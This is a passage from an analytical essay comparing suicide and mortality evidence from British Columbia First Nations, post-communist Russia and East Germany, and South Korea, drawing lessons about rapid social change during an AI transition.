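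The later chapter also says that more than 90 percent of the suicides in 1987–1992 occurred in less than 10 percent of the bands. That would be strong evidence of real differences between communities, but it contradicts the original counts. If 85 communities each had at least one of the 97 deaths, the 19 worst-affected communities had at most 31 of them.

Other figures give better evidence that the risk did vary. Bands in British Columbia are grouped into 29 tribal councils. An average council had about 600 young people, among whom around three suicides would be expected, so perhaps one council would have had none by chance. Six had none, though some of these may have been very small. Chandler and Lalonde also say that more than half of the bands had no suicides in the 14 years from 1987 to 2000. At the earlier youth suicide rate, only about three in ten communities of average size would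 have gone 14 years without one. That comparison is rough, because the chapter does not give the number of deaths in the second period and the communities differed in size.

The comparisons by marker are more reliable than the rates for single bands because they combine deaths from many communities. The published rates imply two suicides among the 2,201 young people in self-governing communities, where there would have been about 13 if the rate had matched that of the other communities. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance if each death were independent of the others.

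But suicides are often not independent of one another. In *Suicide in Brazilian indigenous communities*, a study of reservations in Dourados, 9 of the 19 suicides among children under 15 occurred in households that had more than one suicide. A single cluster in a community without self-government would widen the gap considerably. Only a few bands were self-governing, so the comparison depends on what happened in those few places, no matter how many young people lived there.

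The well-known finding that communities with all six markers had no suicides adds very little to this. Those communities were all self-governing, and self-governing communities as a group had only two suicides.

### Poverty, stability and the direction of cause

Chandler and Lalonde found a correlation of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant, between suicide and an index of poverty based on unemployment, education, job skills, crowding, single parenthood and dependence on government income. They tested poverty because richer communities might find it easier both to run their own services and to prevent youth suicide. Suicide rates also did not differ significantly between urban, rural and remote communities.

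This doesn't rule out poverty as an explanation. Chandler and Lalonde compared the index with each community's own suicide rate, which depends largely on chance in a small community, but they tested the markers by combining deaths across communities. The first method is much more likely to miss a real effect. Nearly all the communities were also poor, which left less variation to study. In the same chapter, Chandler and Lalonde write that wholesale economic reform would be "almost guaranteed to work" against suicide, but that governments are unlikely to try it.

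Poverty plays a larger role in studies of individual records. Kumar and Tjepkema, in *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)*, linked survey answers from across Canada to death records. First Nations adults aged 25 or older were twice as likely to die by suicide as non-Indigenous adults of the same age and sex. Differences in income, work, education and marital status accounted for 66 percent of the excess risk, and adding whether people lived on a reserve raised this to 78 percent. However, the analysis left out people under 25, and because it compared First Nations adults with non-Indigenous adults, it doesn't explain why rates differ among First Nations. The distress that leads to suicide can also cause people to lose a job or a marriage. In Brazil, the poorer of the two largest Dourados reservations had nearly five times the suicide rate of the other, although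 a comparison of two places can't show that income was the reason. Cash payments from tribal casinos provide a better test of the effect of money alone.

Causation might also run the other way. A community that has just lost several young people to suicide may have little energy for years of negotiation with the government, and officials may prefer to hand over services to communities that already look stable. Chandler and Lalonde worried about a version of this problem with child services, so they looked at how many children each community had in care. The average was 1.4 percent in communities that had suicides and 1.1 percent in those that had none. The difference is small, but in the direction one would expect if troubled families made suicide more likely and self-government harder to achieve.

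It is also unclear whether the young people who died had any contact with these institutions. Coroners assigned each death to the person's band of origin, and some of the dead may have been living elsewhere. A community could have a band school and a low suicide rate even if the school made no difference to the students most at risk. Inferring from community rates that the school protected individual students would be an ecological fallacy, which critics also find in Durkheim's work.

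### Culture or control?

Five of the six original markers describe political or administrative control. For example, a band that owns its fire engines is not obviously closer to its traditions than one that relies on a neighbouring town. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, suggest that the markers may capture local autonomy as well as culture. Loggie (2025), in *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit*, explains that Hallett, who later worked with Chandler and Lalonde, proposed calling them measures of "local control." *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* groups the same five markers under advocacy, protest and empowerment, and counts only the cultural buildings as cultural affirmation.

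The results fit this reading reasonably well. Self-government was associated with an 85 percent lower suicide rate, and cultural buildings with only a 23 percent lower rate. But a building is a poor measure of culture, and self-government can't really be separated from the other markers. In the combined data for 1987–2000, every self-governing community also had other markers, and nearly all had most or all of them.

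If control does matter, self-continuity is only one possible reason. A band that runs its own school and clinic also has jobs to offer, and children there can see people like themselves in charge. Young Greenlanders in the 1960s mostly saw Danes in those positions. The markers would capture this effect just as well as a stronger sense of one's past and future, and nobody has yet separated the two.

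During an AI transition, a government could pay generously for a community's languages, festivals and museums while moving decisions about its schools and health care to a distant AI system and the officials who run it. If communities have lower suicide rates because they control such decisions, this policy would remove that protection despite the cultural funding.

First Nations leaders may not accept such a sharp division. Oster and colleagues interviewed ten Cree and Blackfoot leaders in Alberta, who saw the loss of self-determination as a cause of poor health. But the leaders often added that self-determination is of little use unless it is rooted in culture, especially language.

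### Evidence from language

Language is a more direct measure of culture than a fire service. Loggie describes a 2007 study by Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde, who had language data for 152 of the British Columbia bands. In 16 of them, more than half of the people could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. The youth suicide rate was 13 per 100,000 in these communities and 97 in the others. The 16 communities had one youth suicide, and would have had about seven at the rate of the others. The deaths are from the same 1987–1992 period as the first study, so this is not an independent replication.

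In 2014, Oster and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to repeat the work, and Kumar and Tjepkema noted that nobody had published a replication for First Nations outside British Columbia. Oster and colleagues applied the idea to diabetes. Among 31 First Nations in Alberta, diabetes was less common where more people knew the traditional language, even after adjustment for social and economic differences (p = 0.007). The leaders they interviewed suggested that hunting, fishing and traditional food keep people healthier, which could explain the result without a theory of identity.

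Loggie compared changes in five measures of language use between 2001 and 2016 with changes in suicide rates between 1999–2006 and 2007–2014 in all 25 communities of Nunavut. Four measures showed no significant relationship with suicide rates. The fifth was the share of Inuit who mainly spoke Inuktut, the Inuit language, at home. Where that share fell by ten percentage points more than elsewhere, the suicide rate tended to rise by about 40 per 100,000 relative to other communities. This result held after adjustment for income, education and unemployment (p = 0.003), and it would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five measures.

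In 2016, about 91 percent of Inuit in an average Nunavut community still knew Inuktut, so widespread knowledge of the language is clearly not enough to prevent suicide. The language a family speaks at home may matter more than whether people say they know Inuktut. But the 25 communities are small, their suicide rates are unstable, and some of the change in language came after the deaths it is supposed to explain. On average across the communities, the main use of Inuktut at home fell from 71 to 64 percent while the suicide rate also fell, from 98 to 85 per 100,000.

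Studies of individual adolescents are mixed too. Loggie reports that Granheim and colleagues (2021) found no link between speaking Greenlandic well and suicidal behaviour among 399 Greenlandic teenagers, but almost all of them spoke it well, so the study had little chance of finding one. Among 442 Sami teenagers in Norway, those who did not speak Sami well had about 2.5 times the odds of a suicide attempt, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* unexpectedly found that young people whose parents thought their children valued their cultural identity were no less likely to harm themselves, though parents may not be good judges of what their children value.

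### Self-government elsewhere

There is less evidence on self-government outside British Columbia than on language. Loggie describes a study by Newell and colleagues (2020) that used surveys of Canada's four Inuit regions and found that people who were more satisfied with local government rated their own health better. The researchers adjusted for social and economic differences, but feeling well may make people more satisfied with their local government.

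The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona set up its own system for tracking suicidal behaviour. According to *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020*, the system reduced suicide attempts and deaths among adolescents between 2001 and 2014. This evidence is more useful to policymakers because the community took a specific step and the outcome improved afterwards. But it comes from only one community, and rates that start out very high often fall for other reasons.

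Self-government over a large territory has a less encouraging record. Greenland's suicide rate rose fastest just after home rule, and Nunavut's has stayed very high since it became a separate territory in 1999. These cases count against the idea that a transfer of power brings quick relief. They don't refute Chandler and Lalonde, since in both places the disruption came before self-government, and a territorial government may feel almost as distant from a village as a national one.

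No study has followed the same communities before and after they took control. When Chandler and Lalonde published their first results, the Canadian government was already transferring health services to individual bands. If bands took over at different times, researchers could check whether suicide rates fell after each transfer and not before. They would need to combine data from many communities over ten years or more, because a band with 91 young people would have about one youth suicide in ten years, even at the high rates of the late 1980s.

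## The end of communism in Russia and East Germany

Russians and East Germans both lived under communist governments until 1989–91, then got new laws, new currencies and new owners for their workplaces within a few years. East Germans also got West Germany's courts, pensions and hospitals, along with a great deal of money, while Russians got little help as their economy collapsed. Men's life expectancy fell by more than six years in Russia, but in East Germany it rose after a brief setback. East Germany changed at least as fast as Russia, so comparing the two can test the claim that speed alone causes the harm.

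### Russia's mortality crisis

In January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices, and inflation soon wiped out people's savings. The government then gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state firms, and by about 1994 most large firms were privately owned. Output fell by around 40 percent over the decade. President Boris Yeltsin had won a free election in 1991, and a narrow majority endorsed his economic policy in a referendum in April 1993, before most of the deaths.

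Russian men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and women's fell by 3.3 years, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) reports that death rates rose most among men of working age, and by 74 percent among men aged 35 to 44. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* reports that infants and old people did not die first in Russia, although they often do during economic turmoil.

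Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the rise in deaths. Worse health care, changes in diet and material deprivation did not explain it. Alcohol and stress about the future seemed to matter, but much of the increase remained unexplained. Most researchers agree that drinking was the main direct cause, because the deaths that increased most were from alcohol poisoning, violence, accidents, heart attacks and strokes. They disagree about why men drank so much more.

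Russian men did not regain their 1989 life expectancy until 2013, according to IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies*. Their life expectancy reached 68.3 years in 2019 but had fallen to 65.2 by the end of 2025, according to leaked official figures reported by the Belarusian news site Charter 97. Its article, *Россия рухнула до уровня Уганды по продолжительности жизни мужчин* (2026), attributes the latest fall to the war in Ukraine.

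### The case against rapid privatization

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed the speed of privatization. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as having mass privatization if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with a short-term rise of 12.8 percent in the men's death rates, after adjustment for other reforms and changes in income. It was also associated with a 56 percent rise in male unemployment, which they proposed as one way it may have increased deaths.

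The association was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a social organization. Where more than 45 percent did, the estimated rise in deaths was 3.4 percent and not statistically significant. In LSHTM's *Countries undergoing economic change urged to limit social and health costs*, McKee concluded that countries did better if they phased in change and built institutions to help workers adjust.

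This is weak evidence that clubs, churches and unions protect people. The confidence interval for the high-membership countries runs from a 5.4 percent fall in deaths to a 12.3 percent rise, so the effect of privatization there could have been almost as large as the average. Also, the economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach point out that Stuckler and colleagues found the link between privatization and deaths only in the former Soviet Union. If people in central Europe joined more organizations, membership could reflect other advantages of living there.

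Earle and Gehlbach also disputed the main result, in a letter to The Lancet titled *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They recoded the privatization measure to match its published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and gave each country its own long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes substantially weakened the correlation, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate trends, privatization appeared to lower mortality. In a longer paper, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) found no sign that privatization raised deaths across Russian regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that unemployment connected the two.

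Stuckler and colleagues (2010) accused their critics of implausible biological assumptions and "data torture." According to Good Authority's summary, their substantive replies were that mortality was swinging too wildly for separate country trends to make sense, and that workers' stress rose before privatization, so the harm could come first. They have a point about timing, since drinking and suicide can increase within weeks of bad news. But if the harm can come before, during or after the policy, almost any pattern of deaths would fit the theory. The correlation is too sensitive to reasonable choices of method to establish that fast privatization killed people.

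### The end of the anti-alcohol campaign

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute much of the crisis to a policy that began before the transition. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut alcohol production, raised prices, restricted sales and introduced heavy fines for drunkenness at work. State alcohol sales fell by more than half between 1984 and 1988, though home distilling made up part of the difference. The campaign was unpopular and cost the state revenue, so the government officially ended it in October 1988. Drinking returned to its earlier level only in the early 1990s, as the economy was collapsing.

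To separate the two, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared Russian regions by how much people drank before 1985. The campaign and its end should have affected heavy-drinking regions most. Deaths did fall most in those regions in the late 1980s, and then rose most there in the 1990s. The second result changed little when they accounted for each region's income, employment and privatization. They estimate that the campaign prevented about 1.6 million deaths in four years, and that its end led to 2.15 million extra deaths between 1992 and 1995. Some of the people the campaign had saved died a few years later, and the death rate also returned to an upward trend that dated from the 1960s.

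If this is right, 1989 is a misleading starting point, because the campaign was still holding deaths down. But the estimate is too large to take literally. Russia had about 2.11 million more deaths in 1992–95 than it would have had at the 1989 level, and the model's estimate of deaths due to the end of the campaign is slightly higher than that, which would leave none due to inflation, lost work or despair. The confidence intervals are wide, and Bhattacharya and colleagues claim only to explain a large share of the crisis.

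Evidence from other countries gives some support to the view that the end of the anti-alcohol campaign contributed to Russia's rise in deaths. Deaths followed a similar path in the Baltic states, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, which also had the campaign. The pattern was milder in Soviet republics with many Muslims, where people drank less. The Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Poland never had the campaign, and their overall death rates followed a different course. However, *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hungary's death rate among people aged 35 to 39 was 45 percent higher in 1994 than in 1988, even without the campaign. Lawrence King, who worked on the 2009 privatization study, co-wrote the paper.

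Azarova and colleagues reanalysed the regional data and reported that the rebound in deaths appeared only in 18 eastern regions with about a fifth of Russia's population. This overstates what they found. They chose the eastern group partly because those regions had the most influence on the original estimate. In the rest of Russia, the estimates for 1992–95 still add up to about four-fifths of the original total, although they are less precise and only the 1994 estimate is statistically significant.

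They raise a more serious problem by measuring how much drinking fell during the campaign, rather than how much people drank before it. If the campaign had mainly postponed deaths, the regions with the largest falls in drinking should have had the largest rebounds in deaths. They did not, and across 534 towns in European Russia, larger falls in drinking went with fewer deaths later. Nobody knows exactly how much people distilled at home, so these figures are uncertain too, but they make it unlikely that the end of the campaign explains nearly the whole crisis.

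### Fast and slow towns

The best evidence on privatization comes from towns where one firm dominated the economy. These firms had provided housing, health care, meals, child care and holidays as well as wages. After privatization, these services ended or passed to local governments that could not afford them. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared ten towns where the main firm transferred at least 90 percent of its shares within two years with ten where it transferred less than half. The study matched the towns on features such as size, income, health care and earlier death rates. Interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners.

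Among 12,086 men aged 20 to 69, the death rate between 1992 and 1998 was 17 percent higher in the fast towns after adjustment for education and occupation. Adjusting for drinking, smoking, hardship and marital status as well reduced the difference to 13 percent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 26 percent. The estimates for women were similar in size but mostly not statistically significant, partly because far fewer women died.

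Three checks make the result more convincing. Men's death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatization. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, so the gap does not seem to come from the kinds of families that lived in fast towns. The gap also barely changed when Azarova and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, adjusted for the fall in drinking under Gorbachev and for the price of vodka.

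*Privatisation and mortality in Russia* (Vlassov and Vishnevsky, 2017) suggests other explanations. Healthy young people may have left the towns that privatized quickly. The state also banned the early privatization of some firms, and their towns may have kept privileged supplies of goods for longer. The earlier check cannot rule this out, since these supplies would have mattered most when ordinary shops and services were failing. With only twenty towns, a few unusual ones could also change the result substantially.

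If the effect is real, unemployment probably does not explain much of it, because the same share of men, 13 percent, had been without work in the 1990s in both groups of towns. Lost services or fear for the future may have mattered more. Men without work had a death rate 40 percent higher than that of unskilled labourers, but some of them were probably out of work because they were already ill.

Even if the privatization study is correct, fast privatization accounts for only a minority of the rise in deaths. Premature deaths among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. If every man in Russia had lived in a town that privatized quickly, slower privatization would have prevented roughly a third of that rise, by the privatization study's estimate. The real share must be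 smaller, since many firms changed hands slowly or not at all.

Belarus kept most of its industry in state hands. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* reports that the gap in male death rates between the two countries narrowed after 1985 and widened again after 1991. Russia's faster reforms could explain the widening, but so could the end of the anti-alcohol campaign, if the campaign had saved more lives in Russia than in Belarus.

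The evidence therefore suggests that both explanations are partly right. Cheap and plentiful alcohol made the crisis far deadlier, and the end of the campaign helped cause it. Rapid privatization probably added to the deaths in towns that depended on one firm, but the comparison between countries adds little evidence for this.

Women lived through the same inflation and reforms, but their life expectancy fell half as much as men's. Azarova and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that men drank to make up for losing their status as providers, while women kept their responsibilities at home, which gave their lives some meaning. Heavy drinking was also much less acceptable for women. In Greenland, too, most of those who died by suicide were men. The Russian pattern fits the idea that losing a role is dangerous when nothing replaces it, but men already drank more before the transition,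 which could explain much of the difference.

### East Germany's overnight transition

East Germans had a clearer say in their transition than Russians did, at least at the start. In the free election of March 1990, the alliance that promised the quickest unification came first with 48 percent of the vote. On 1 July the West German mark became East Germany's currency, with wages converted at one to one. On 3 October East Germany joined the Federal Republic, and almost all West German law took effect there, along with the West German welfare system.

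East German firms suddenly had to pay wages in a strong currency, while their customers could buy western goods and their markets in the Soviet bloc were disappearing. The Treuhand, a public agency, took over the state's firms and sold, split up or closed nearly all of them by the end of 1994. Employment fell by about a third in roughly three years. Many older workers retired early, and others went into retraining or public work schemes, or found jobs in the west.

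Unlike most Russians, East Germans could rely on a generous welfare state. During the 1990s, western Germany sent the east roughly 4 to 5 percent of its output each year, much of it for pensions, unemployment benefits and other social spending. *Closing the life expectancy gap* shows that by 1995, social security benefits per person in the east had overtaken those in the west. Most households ended up materially better off, even though many people had lost their jobs.

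East Germans kept their language, their families and usually their homes, and joined a country most of them already saw as partly their own. But former factory managers, teachers of Marxist philosophy and army officers often found their experience counted for little. Many workers also lost the clubs, clinics, nurseries and holidays their firms had provided.

### What happened to East Germans' health and happiness

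| Life expectancy at birth, in years | East, 1990 | West, 1990 | East, 2017 | West, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76.3 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Men | 69.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |

These figures come from *30 years of German unification*. *Regional Mortality Disparities in Germany* reports that men's death rates did rise briefly after reunification, largely because more young men died in traffic accidents. Alcohol-related injuries and deaths on the roads also jumped in the mid-1990s and took until the early 2000s to fall to the western level. Otherwise, deaths in the east fell at all ages and from all major causes. Eastern women had almost caught up with western women by 2000, but the gap for men has barely narrowed since 2002.

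East Germany's suicide rate also fell after reunification. It had long been roughly one and a half times West Germany's, but it came much closer to the western rate. In Greenland, suicide rose steeply when the children of the reform years reached their teens and twenties. East Germans who were small children in 1990 are now in their late thirties and have had no comparable rise in suicide, so the delayed harm seen in Greenland does not follow every abrupt transition.

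East Germany's fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, fell from about 1.6 in 1989 to under 0.8 in 1994, one of the steepest peacetime falls on record. Presumably few women wanted to start a family when they did not know who would employ them or pay for child care. The fall exaggerates how many children people gave up, because East German women, who had usually become mothers in their early twenties, began to wait longer, as western women did. Fertility caught up with the western rate by about 2008, but has recently fallen below it again.

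The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, is the best record of how East Germans felt. It began work in the east in June 1990, a few weeks before the new currency arrived. By 1991 average life satisfaction there had dropped about half a point, to roughly 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. That was more than a point below the west. It then recovered, quickly at first and later with setbacks. By 2020 the gap with the west was only a few tenths of a point.

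The early fall in wellbeing fits Durkheim's theory of sudden gains, but fear of unemployment explains it at least as well. Pay and pensions were rising at the time, so higher incomes did not immediately make up for the disruption.

### Why health recovered but resentment lasted

Old people account for much of the recovery. Deaths fell fastest among pensioners, according to *Levelling up*, which credits large increases in eastern pensions as well as new hospital equipment, medicines and nursing care. Pensioners received these benefits without the risk of losing a job.

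*The importance of regional availability of health care for old age survival* found that East Germans over 65 quickly caught up with the western average, but for people under 65 the gap in years lived remained or even grew. Men over 65 gained 4.7 years of life after 1989 in towns with university hospitals and 3.9 years elsewhere in the east, after gaining only about half a year in the 1980s. Better hospitals probably helped, but men in places without a university hospital still saw most of the same improvement.

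The figures for people under 65 suggest that money and medicine did less for those whose working lives the transition had interrupted. They still lived longer than before, and smoking and drinking may explain part of the remaining gap. Researchers also disagree about how much reunification contributed to the overall recovery. Still, overall life expectancy doesn't show that the people who gained most were those with the least to lose from changes in work.

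The lasting damage was mainly to trust and social standing. In a survey that the federal government published in 2019, 57 percent of East Germans said they felt like second-class citizens. East Germans are also much less satisfied with democracy than West Germans. In the 2025 federal election, about a third of voters in the east chose the far-right AfD, compared with fewer than a fifth in the west. Social cohesion suffered early on. In 1991 and 1992, mobs attacked housing for foreign workers and asylum seekers in Hoyerswerda and Rostock while neighbours cheered.

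One likely reason is that West Germans designed and ran most of the new system. They took over many of the leading posts in eastern courts, ministries, universities and companies, and East Germans are still badly underrepresented in such posts. Danish officials and skilled workers held a similar position in Greenland. A government can raise pensions by passing a law and equip a hospital within a year or two, but it takes much longer for local people to become judges and professors. Receiving benefits in the meantime doesn't show them that anyone needs their skills.

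This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. People may have learned to distrust the state under the dictatorship, but that would not explain why the AfD also came first among voters under 25 in the Saxony and Thuringia elections of 2024. More than a million people moved west, many of them young and well educated, so those who stayed may have been the more discontented. Wages and especially inherited wealth are still lower in the east. Many East Germans are satisfied with their own lives but angry about how the country treats people like them, and a survey of life satisfaction alone would not measure that anger.

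### What the pair shows about speed

Rapid reform is compatible with good health. East Germany changed its currency, laws and welfare system within months, while Russia's main reforms took several years, yet East Germans did not die at higher rates than Russians. Several other central European countries also reformed quickly, and life expectancy in the region began to recover between 1991 and 1993, according to IZA World of Labor. In the Baltic states it recovered from 1995 or 1996.

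More money alone might not have made Russia do as well as East Germany. Russian men drank far more dangerously than East German men, and Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign had just ended. Russia also had to build courts, tax offices and banks, which East Germany could take over from the west. In East Germany, a slower transition with the same transfers might have saved more jobs and left less resentment, but many people would probably not have waited for it, since they were free to move west.

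Hungary is a somewhat useful comparison because, unlike East Germany, it had no rich western counterpart to support it. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023) compares towns in Hungary and European Russia and finds that men's deaths rose where industry declined, partly because men under stress drank more. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia did, but its social and economic policies offset the effect. This suggests that such policies can protect people without transfers as large as Germany's, although Hungary and Russia also differed in other ways.

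The timing of the support may have mattered as much as its size. East Germans got western unemployment insurance and pensions on the same day as the western currency, before most of the job losses. In Russia's company towns, the firm was the welfare system, so people could lose their security and services at the same time. A country where health insurance or housing depends on having a job would face the same problem if AI replaced workers quickly.

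East Germans also had the advantage of joining a society whose rules already worked, whereas Russians lived through the change while people were still fighting over the new rules. An abrupt transition to benign AI would be more like Russia's in this respect, even if governments could afford support on the German scale.

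## Rapid modernization in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both went from poor farming countries to industrial ones within a few decades and, unlike East Germany, neither had a rich partner to pay for the change. Suicide rose steeply in South Korea, mostly among old people, but fell by more than half in China, which suggests that speed alone does not damage mental health. However, Chinese people became less satisfied with their lives over part of the same period.

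### How the two countries changed

Between 1960 and 1990, South Korea's real income per person rose about ninefold, and the share of people living in cities rose from about 28 percent to 74 percent. Real income per person has more than tripled since then. Authoritarian governments directed the industrialization for most of the period before 1987, so voters had little say in it, though millions of families chose to move to the cities. Koreans kept their language, their country and strong family ties, but ageing farmers lost authority over sons and daughters who earned wages elsewhere. The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls this "compressed modernity", in which changes that took other countries a century or more happen within decades, so people live by old and new rules at the same time.

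In China, Communist Party leaders began market reforms in 1978. Between 1990 and 2010, income per person rose about sixfold and the urban share of the population rose from about a quarter to half. Farming families regained control over what they grew, and many young people left for factory jobs. Workers in state firms did worse. They had expected jobs for life, with housing and health care, but tens of millions lost those jobs in the late 1990s. The country kept its language, its government and much of its family life.

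### Suicide in South Korea since the 1980s

South Korea's official series on causes of death begins in 1983, so it doesn't cover suicide rates in the 1960s and 1970s, when much of the upheaval took place. *A closer look at the increase in suicide rates in South Korea* (Kwon, Chun and Cho, 2009) gives rates by sex and age for the next two decades.

| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | 1986–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 | 2001–05 |
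|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 20–24 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Men aged 40–44 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Men aged 60–64 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 42.3 | 65.2 |
| Men aged 75–79 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 69.6 | 127.0 |
| Women aged 20–24 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Women aged 75–79 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 54.7 |
| All men under 80, adjusted for age | 15.3 | 15.0 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| All women under 80, adjusted for age | 5.8 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

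Suicide was still fairly uncommon in South Korea after thirty years of extremely fast growth, and it stayed that way until the mid-1990s. Greenland had a similar delay, but there suicide rose among people who had been children during the reforms. In South Korea, the worst affected were people who had lived through the whole transformation as adults, while men in their early twenties were slightly less likely to die by suicide in 2001–05 than in the late 1980s.

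Among men born between 1924 and 1928, the rate rose from 23.8 in the late 1980s, when they were in their early sixties, to 127 by their late seventies. Ageing explains only a small part of this increase, and the rest reflects a change that affected old people in particular. Men who were already in their late seventies in the late 1980s had a rate of 37.4.

Better recording probably exaggerates the rise in South Korea's suicide rate. According to *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects on Suicide Mortality in South Korea, 1992–2015* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2018), death statistics have improved since 1999, and officials probably now class as suicides many deaths they would once have called accidents. But better recording can't explain a jump in 1998, before the statistics improved, or the fall after about 2010.

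South Korea's overall suicide rate peaked at 31.7 per 100,000 in 2011, fell below 26 in 2020–22, and climbed back to 29.1 in 2024 (asiae.co.kr, *Suicide Rate in South Korea Hits Highest Level Since 2011*, 2026). In 2025 it was 27.8. The age-adjusted rate was 24.9, more than double the average of 10.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Jun, *Suicide leads causes of death among teens to 40s, cancer from 50s*, 2026). Suicides in the first half of 2026 were down another 11.8 percent from a year earlier (김, *자살예방의 날, 상반기 사망자 11.8% 급감 속 관심 절실*, 2026). Meanwhile, life expectancy has reached 83.7 years, two and a half years above the OECD average (박, *오래 사는데 더 불행한 한국…자살률 OECD 21년째 1위*, 2026).

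### The 1997 financial crisis

In late 1997 a financial crisis spread across Asia. South Korea's income per person fell from $11,200 to $7,400 in a year, though much of that fall came from the won losing value against the dollar. Suicides jumped in 1998, especially among men aged 25 to 64 and people over 65.

The crisis is a good explanation for the jump but not for the decade that followed. The economy recovered quickly, but suicide soon started rising again and went well past its 1998 level. In Thailand, which the crisis also hit hard, the suicide rate reached 8.6 in 1999 and fell to 7.8 by 2002. Finland had a deep recession in the 1990s without a rise in suicide. Kwon and colleagues point to changes that outlasted the Korean crisis, such as less secure jobs and higher inequality. These changes might explain the rise among men in their forties, but they are less likely to explain the rise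 among people over 75, most of whom no longer had careers.

Park and colleagues argue that the trouble began earlier, since in their model the risk common to all ages was already rising in 1991. This is weak evidence because their data start in 1991. In the longer series above, the men's rate in 1991–95 was no higher than in the five years before.

### Old people between family support and pensions

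Korean parents traditionally relied on their children, mostly their sons, to look after them in old age. South Korea introduced a national pension in 1988 but did not extend it to most workers until 1999. Payments depended on years of contributions, and someone who retired in 1995 had contributed for seven years at most.

A farmer born in 1926 might have sold land in the 1970s to put a son through university. This was a sensible way to save for retirement when sons were expected to support their parents. But by the time the farmer was 75, society no longer took that support for granted, and the son might be living in a small flat in Seoul and paying his own children's school fees. Life expectancy also rose by ten years for men and more than eight for women between 1986 and 2005, so parents needed help for longer. About 30 percent of Koreans over 65 were still in the labour market, compared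 with 15 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Sweden.

On this account, speed mattered because family support weakened faster than pensions could grow. In a country that urbanized over a century, each generation would have had time to see the change coming and save.

The comparison with Japan is consistent with this. *A population-based analysis of increasing rates of suicide mortality* compared the two countries from 1985 to 2010 and found that suicide peaked at ages 55 to 59 in Japan, where the pension system was much older, but rose steadily with age in South Korea. *Time Trends and Predictions of Suicide Mortality for People Aged 70 Years* adds that the 1997 crisis affected old people much less in Japan and Singapore. Mental health also doesn't have to get worse with age. *Increased prevalence of depression in South Korea from 2002 to 2013* found that depression was most common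 among people in their late seventies and early eighties, but it cites Canadian research in which the risk of depression declined with age.

It is harder to say whether old Koreans suffered more from lack of money or from loss of status. The poverty figures for old Koreans count people with less than half the median income. Many of those below that line in 2005 probably ate better and had warmer homes than they did in 1965. They may have suffered from being poor in a rich country, or from losing their place in the family. *Suicidal ideation associated with depression and social support* says that rapid change reduced the status and role of older Koreans faster than elsewhere, and that others came to see them as unproductive and dependent. That is plausible, but the paper offers it as background and doesn't test it. Poverty and loss of status also mostly affected the same people, so their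 effects are hard to separate.

### The basic pension as a buffer

In 2008 the government introduced a small pension that required no contributions, and in 2014 it roughly doubled the amount, to as much as 200,000 won (then about $200) a month for the poorer 70 percent of people over 65. The suicide rate among old people fell afterwards, as we would expect if poverty was driving it. The figures below come from the national statistics office (통계청) and its release on causes of death, *2023년 사망원인통계 결과* (2024).

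| Age | Suicides per 100,000, 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 4.9 | 7.9 | +61% |
| 20–29 | 18.0 | 22.2 | +23% |
| 30–39 | 28.4 | 26.4 | −7% |
| 40–49 | 32.7 | 31.6 | −3% |
| 50–59 | 38.1 | 32.5 | −15% |
| 60–69 | 40.7 | 30.7 | −25% |
| 70–79 | 66.9 | 39.0 | −42% |
| 80 and over | 94.7 | 59.4 | −37% |

The national rate fell only from 28.5 to 27.3 over those ten years, even though old people's rates fell a lot, because there are now many more old people and their rates are still the highest. People who were in their sixties in 2013 had about the same rate ten years later, in their seventies. In the generation before them, the rate rose steeply between those ages.

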